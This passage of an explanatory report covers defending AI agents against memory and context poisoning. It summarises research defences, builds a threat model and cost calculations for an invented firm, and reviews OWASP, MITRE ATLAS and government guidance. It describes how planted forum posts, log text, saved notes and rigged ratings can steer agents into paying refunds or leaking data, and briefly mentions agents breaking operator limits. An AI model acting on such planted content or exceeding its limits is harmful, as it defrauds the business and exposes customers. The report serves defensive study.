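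Louck also tested a rule that relied on lineage and blocked every note of unclear origin. It stopped attacks that had passed through a summary, but also blocked every legitimate action based on such notes. It let through 74% of attacks in which a trusted tool had repeated the attacker's text, because the lineage then pointed to the tool. Louck's own design treats a tool's output as untrusted if its input was.

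A check can also take the agent's earlier actions into account. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second memory that the agent never reads. A small model updates it with facts that matter for safety, such as "this document is confidential" or "this contact works elsewhere", and checks each proposed action against it. This can reveal a harmful sequence of steps that look harmless individually, such as finding a file, looking up a contact and sending an email.

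The defence cut attack success from 100% to 8.3% against users who built such sequences. It cut the success of instructions repeated in outside content to 0%, with no loss of usefulness. When attackers knew the design and tried to corrupt both the second memory and the judge, their success rate was 12.5%. In the first test, the agent completed 17 of the 18 harmless tasks held back for testing (94.4%), which is a small sample. The defence needed training, because an untrained version blocked everything.

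Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the attacks they defend against. Their results cover a single run of an agent, and a note planted before that run could look like ordinary context. Shadow memory might still catch the resulting action, but it would need to be tested on stored attacks to show that it works.

### Removing an entry and its descendants

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining a false entry and recording its lineage before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence of what else the entry affected. The operator then needs to find the entry's *descendants*, meaning every summary, rule or procedure that the agent derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents learned new skills from old ones. Removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing all their descendants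 as well recovered more, though not all of it.

An agent may repeat a wrong answer even after all the memories behind it are deleted. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had a false record of a button's name, derived a fact from it, and then saved a short answer based on that fact. One repair method deleted all three memories, but the agent produced the same wrong name again. It recovered only when the software also replayed the task from corrected evidence.

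Removing poisoned memories can also delete harmless ones. In *MemSecBench* (2026), repair removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 entries in a store and scored recovery from 0 to 1, giving zero both for doing nothing and for wiping the store. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 because the false entries read like ordinary facts. Provenance and *rollback*, which restores an earlier state, did better. No automatic method short of wiping the store could remove a command embedded in an otherwise correct record, so *memorywire* quarantines those records for a person to edit.

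Suppose a false note entered the agent's memory at Northgate, an invented company, on 3 March and staff found it on 24 March. The agent has saved 900 notes since a backup on 2 March, and 13 of them are the false note and notes derived from it. Restoring the backup removes all 13 without lineage records, but it also loses 887 good notes. Tracing the lineage removes the 13 and keeps the 887, provided that no link is missing. Neither method recovers a refund the agent has already paid, so the company also needs a log of which notes each payment relied on.

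### Recommended controls without test results

Dash and colleagues recommend a filter that separates trusted from untrusted text before the agent summarises a long session, and monitoring for unsafe entries after the agent saves them. They did not test either control. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds that current defences typically check an entry only when it is written. It recommends safeguards including expiry dates, but *MemPoison* leaves the effect of ageing memories to future work.

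Human approval is the most surprising gap in the evidence, because many designs depend on it. Jiang and colleagues used language models and a simulated user who never made mistakes, and they say the effort required of real reviewers still needs to be measured. An employee who sees 40 requests a day may spot a false bank account more reliably than a small Qwen model, or may approve every request.

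## A worked threat model for one company

A *threat model* sets out who could attack a system, how, and with what result, so that its owner can decide which protections are worth their cost. In IT Pro, David Kasabji advises firms to start by finding out where their AI systems keep information between sessions and what those systems may do. Northgate, the invented heating firm, can ask the same questions about every data store its agents read. Northgate's figures below are also invented.

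### Stores, writers and powers

| Store | Direct writers | Indirect writers | Read by | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records: enquiries, order notes, refund forms | Anyone with a browser; staff | Callers and emailers whose words staff copy in | Sales agent, support agent | Sales: search all records, email anyone. Support: pay refunds, change contact details |
| Help index: manuals, policies, customer forum | Technical writers; anyone with a forum account | Anyone whose text a customer copies into the forum | Support agent | Answer customers, pay refunds, save notes |
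| Server logs | No outsider | Anyone who sends the website a request | Operations agent | Restart services, install software, change settings, open tickets |
| Shared support memory | Support staff | Customers whose messages become notes; authors of posts the agent reads | Support agent, sales agent | As above |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Any user of the support chat | Anyone who persuades users to rate a certain way | Retraining process | Change how the support model answers everyone |

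The support agent needs the most attention because it reads outsiders' text in three of the five stores and can pay out money. The operations agent reads only logs, but it has the widest technical powers on the list. The sales agent can search the support memory, so a claim a customer makes to support could end up in a quote to someone else.

This model covers outsiders only. Dishonest employees, stolen staff passwords and compromised software suppliers need separate treatment.

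### Where outsiders' text meets authority

A *trust boundary* is a point where content from a less trusted source reaches something with more authority and the company must check or restrict that content.

| Boundary | What may cross | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry to the sales agent's tools | Product, postcode, summary | Typed fields, plus a summary that may appear only as text in a message |
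| Refund claim to payment | Order number, reason | A number that belongs to that customer's account, and a choice from a list |
| New bank details to payment | Account number | A value on hold until the customer confirms it on a verified phone number |
| Forum post to the support agent's answer | Everyday advice | Text labelled as a customer's opinion |
| Website request to the operations agent's diagnosis | Type, time and number of errors | Log lines with numbered labels in place of the visitor's words |
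| Support conversation to shared memory | Facts about that customer; repair tips | A note tied to the customer's record, or a draft that waits for review |
| Rating to the model's weights | Approval or disapproval | A random sample, with at most five ratings per account in each round |
| Agent's reply to a browser or inbox | Text | Plain text without outside images or links |

The last boundary faces outwards, and is there to stop private data from leaving.

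Someone might falsely claim that Northgate refunds boilers for five years. If they post the claim on a forum, it can't influence the agent's answers about refunds, because those answers draw only on official pages. If a customer pastes it into the support chat, the agent will read it, but the claim can't be saved to the shared memory, which accepts no refund rules. Even if both checks failed, the payment tool would still take the purchase date from the order system and the 60-day limit from the company's settings.

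### How much harm one false note does

Suppose the rule against saving refund policies isn't yet in place, and a customer's message contains the five-year claim. The agent has a 30% chance of saving the claim as a note. If it does, the agent retrieves the note in 5% of later sessions and acts on it in 25% of those. Staff discover the note after 2,000 sessions.

expected harmful sessions = 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 2,000 = 7.5

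Northgate's 12 support staff open about 100 sessions between them each working day, so 2,000 sessions take about four weeks.

The expected 7.5 harmful sessions is an average of two very different outcomes. There is a 70% chance that the agent never saves the claim and no harm follows. If it saves the claim, the company can expect 25 harmful sessions. The table therefore also gives the chance of at least one harmful session, assuming sessions are independent once the claim is in memory.

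| Change | Expected harmful sessions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 30% |
| Halve the chance of writing | 3.75 | 15% |
| Halve the chance of retrieval | 3.75 | 30% |
| Halve the chance of action | 3.75 | 30% |
| Halve the sessions before discovery | 3.75 | 30% |
| Halve both writing and retrieval | 1.9 | 15% |
| Halve writing, retrieval and action | 0.9 | 15% |
| Discover the note ten times sooner | 0.75 | 28% |

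Finding the note after two days instead of four weeks prevents nine-tenths of the expected harm but barely lowers the chance of at least one harmful session. Quick discovery helps against small, repeated losses, such as wrongful refunds, but does little against an attack that needs to work only once, such as emailing out the customer list. To stop that kind of attack, Northgate has to keep the text out or limit what the agent can do. AM-Sentry, from *When Agents Remember Too Much*, acts on both writing and retrieval.

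The table assumes that Northgate can change one factor and leave the others alone, which may be wrong.

A filter, for instance, may remove only the least dangerous text. Suppose half the planted notes are crude and half are well written, and the agent acts on 10% of the crude notes it retrieves and 40% of the well-written ones, so the average is still 25%. A filter that catches every crude note halves the chance of writing to 15%, but the agent acts on 40% of the remaining notes it retrieves. The expected number therefore falls to 6, rather than the 3.75 it would be if the average had stayed at 25%.

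Staff may find a note only after a complaint. If 4% of harmful sessions lead to one, they will find the note after 25 harmful sessions on average, however rarely the agent retrieves it. Halving the retrieval rate would then double the time the note stays in memory, and the expected number of harmful sessions would remain 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. With an expiry date or regular checks that don't wait for complaints, less frequent retrieval would reduce that number.

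The earlier memory tests showed two more links between factors. Adding phrases to help retrieval made the text less likely to be saved intact, and records of harmful sessions added more copies that later searches could find.

The expected loss also depends on how much each harmful session costs. If every one led to a £1,500 refund, the expected loss would be £11,250. A £200 limit on automatic refunds would cut that to £1,500 at most, assuming each session produces one refund and a person refuses the larger claims. Once the payment tool checks purchase dates itself, the note can't release money, and the agent's worst mistake is to tell a customer the wrong refund period.

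Ratings need a different calculation, because a retrained model has no retrieval step and discovery alone doesn't end the harm.

### Controls for each store

| Store | Controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | The sales agent reads only the open record and can message only colleagues; the support agent can't change contact details; staff phone to confirm new bank details | Strangers can always write here and staff open every enquiry, so limits on data and actions offer more than filters |
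| Help index | A separate search of official pages, which alone supply answers on refunds, prices and safety; labels on forum posts | A post written to match a question can outrank the official policy |
| Server logs | Numbered labels replace visitors' text; the operations agent can no longer install software or change settings | An attacker can cause real errors and supply a false explanation that fits them |
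| Shared memory | No refund rules; customer notes used only for that customer; review of general tips; source labels; expiry after 90 days without renewal | One note can affect 12 people's sessions, and preventing the write is the surest way to prevent any harm |
| Ratings | Only customers with a real order; five per account; random sampling; a week's delay; staff read changed answers on refunds, payments and gas safety | Nobody can delete one false rating from a trained model, so the checks must come before release |

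The change to the operations agent takes away its ability to install software. In a typical month the agent makes 20 repairs, of which 14 are restarts. If engineers take over the other six at 15 minutes each, they spend an hour and a half a month on them. Some faults will also last longer at night, when an engineer has to wake up first. The extra work and delay are minor compared with the harm of an attacker's software running on a live server. Replacing visitors' text in the logs might be enough by itself, but a new version of the website could start recording a field that nobody has listed for replacement. If an attacker's text reached the agent through that field, the agent would still be unable to install anything.

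The agent can still restart services, but only once per hour for each service. Without this limit, a visitor could repeatedly cause errors so that the agent's restarts keep the website down.

Northgate accepts the risk that the support agent will repeat planted forum advice on everyday matters, such as thermostat schedules. The agent uses the forum in about 600 answers a month. If one in 200 of those repeats something planted, and each costs £30 in follow-up calls, the loss is £90 a month. Removing the forum would send staff about 150 more questions a month at £6 each, or £900. The £90 estimate could be too low, because a post that quietly promotes a rival's thermostat may never lead to a complaint. But keeping the forum would be cheaper even if the loss were five times as high.

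This decision doesn't cover gas or electrical safety, where one wrong answer could injure someone. The head of support is responsible for the decision and will review it if staff find more than ten planted answers in a month.

### OWASP's entry on memory poisoning

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts. The sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida quotes the entry's nine guidelines and checks a personal project, a health-tracking assistant, against them.

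Northgate already follows several of OWASP's recommendations, including separate memories, source records and expiry. Microsoft's (2026) principles for AI memory also begin with establishing intent and provenance before anything is saved. But OWASP goes further than Northgate's plan by warning against automatically saving an agent's own output as trusted memory. Northgate reviews general tips but not notes about individual customers. It should mark those notes as unreviewed and keep payment decisions independent of them. OWASP also recommends watching for suspicious rates of writing, so Northgate could raise an alert when one customer's messages produce 20 notes in a day.

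Velida's check found a kind of store that Northgate's inventory lacks. The health assistant caches tool results for up to an hour and labels them by date but not by session number, so one session could receive another's result. This hardly matters with a single user, but if Northgate's support agent caches order details the same way, one customer's data could affect another customer's answer. The company should add caches and saved chats to the inventory and file each cached result under the customer's number. It should also add the agents' configuration files, because a co-lead of the entry, writing for OWASP, argues that a poisoned configuration can influence an agent just as a poisoned memory can.

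OWASP's guidelines leave the details to each company, which can get them wrong. One guideline is to require two factors before an agent uses a high-impact memory, such as a provenance score and a tag showing that a person has verified it. Velida's sample code accepts any message less than 24 hours old in place of the human check, and new messages start with a perfect trust score. A claim that a customer planted in the morning could therefore pass both tests that afternoon. Northgate should require the human check however old the memory is.

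None of the nine guidelines covers ratings used to retrain a model. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists slow drift in stored knowledge and spread between agents among the patterns in the entry, but it does not list feedback.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Attacks on the help index fall under *RAG Poisoning*, which includes false information as well as planted instructions, and *Retrieval Content Crafting*, which covers writing content so that users' searches find it. Attacks on customer records and logs fit *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, in which an attacker leaves content where an agent's tool will fetch it. Attacks on shared notes fit *Memory*, and the broader *AI Agent Context Poisoning* also covers earlier messages in a saved conversation.

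These names make incidents easier to compare. Microsoft, for example, classified the "summarise with AI" prompts as context poisoning and prompt injection. ATLAS also describes an earlier step, in which the attacker finds out what a search index contains. Northgate could test for this by asking its public support chat where its answers come from.

ATLAS doesn't estimate how likely an attack is at a particular company, and its advice on defence is uneven. PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, a third-party copy of an ATLAS entry, recommends validating memory updates externally and checking retrieved memories before an agent acts. PromptRiskDB's *RAG Poisoning* lists no defences, though the copy may be out of date. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, doesn't yet link these techniques to the parts of a system they affect.

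The techniques above don't cover ratings. Northgate could classify false ratings under ATLAS's older, more general technique for poisoning training data, but it would still have to work out how many ratings to accept from one account.

### Government guidance

The most practical government advice for Northgate is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell companies to build threat models with OWASP and ATLAS, assign owners to risks, and have designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

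One of their examples is similar to Northgate's support desk. An agent sorts support tickets and checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool can then use those old permissions to reach account functions, and later the agents that handle billing and refunds. Northgate's plan didn't specify a permission check at every payment, but it should.

The agencies also want companies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Northgate can argue that a refund under £200 to a verified account is low-risk, but it would struggle to argue that customer records aren't sensitive. If Northgate followed the advice strictly, it would keep the sales agent away from them. The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in phases, so as a partial compromise Northgate could begin with a sales agent that only drafts replies from the open record.

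Some of the agencies' advice is less useful against poisoning. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but at Northgate, three agents that had all read the same false note might all approve. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs, which protects evidence but doesn't stop a website visitor from putting text in them.

NIST, the US standards institute, has published more specialised guidance, which Biometric Update describes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for fixed access decisions as part of the protection against confused deputies. This supports having the payment tool read the order system directly. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles.

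NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without direction from the operator or an attacker. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance treats actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so an agent following a planted command at Northgate wouldn't be a control incident. Nor would an agent relying on a false purchase date, because it would still be doing its task within its limits. Northgate would have to handle both through its ordinary security and fraud procedures.

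NIST is preparing more guidance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presents a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, including data poisoning, that is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the taxonomy as a common language for later practice guides. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving training data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

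For now, Northgate has little guidance on user ratings. The six-agency document mentions corrupted training data in one sentence and doesn't discuss ratings, so the company has to set its own limits on accounts and sampling, and keep an earlier model ready to restore.
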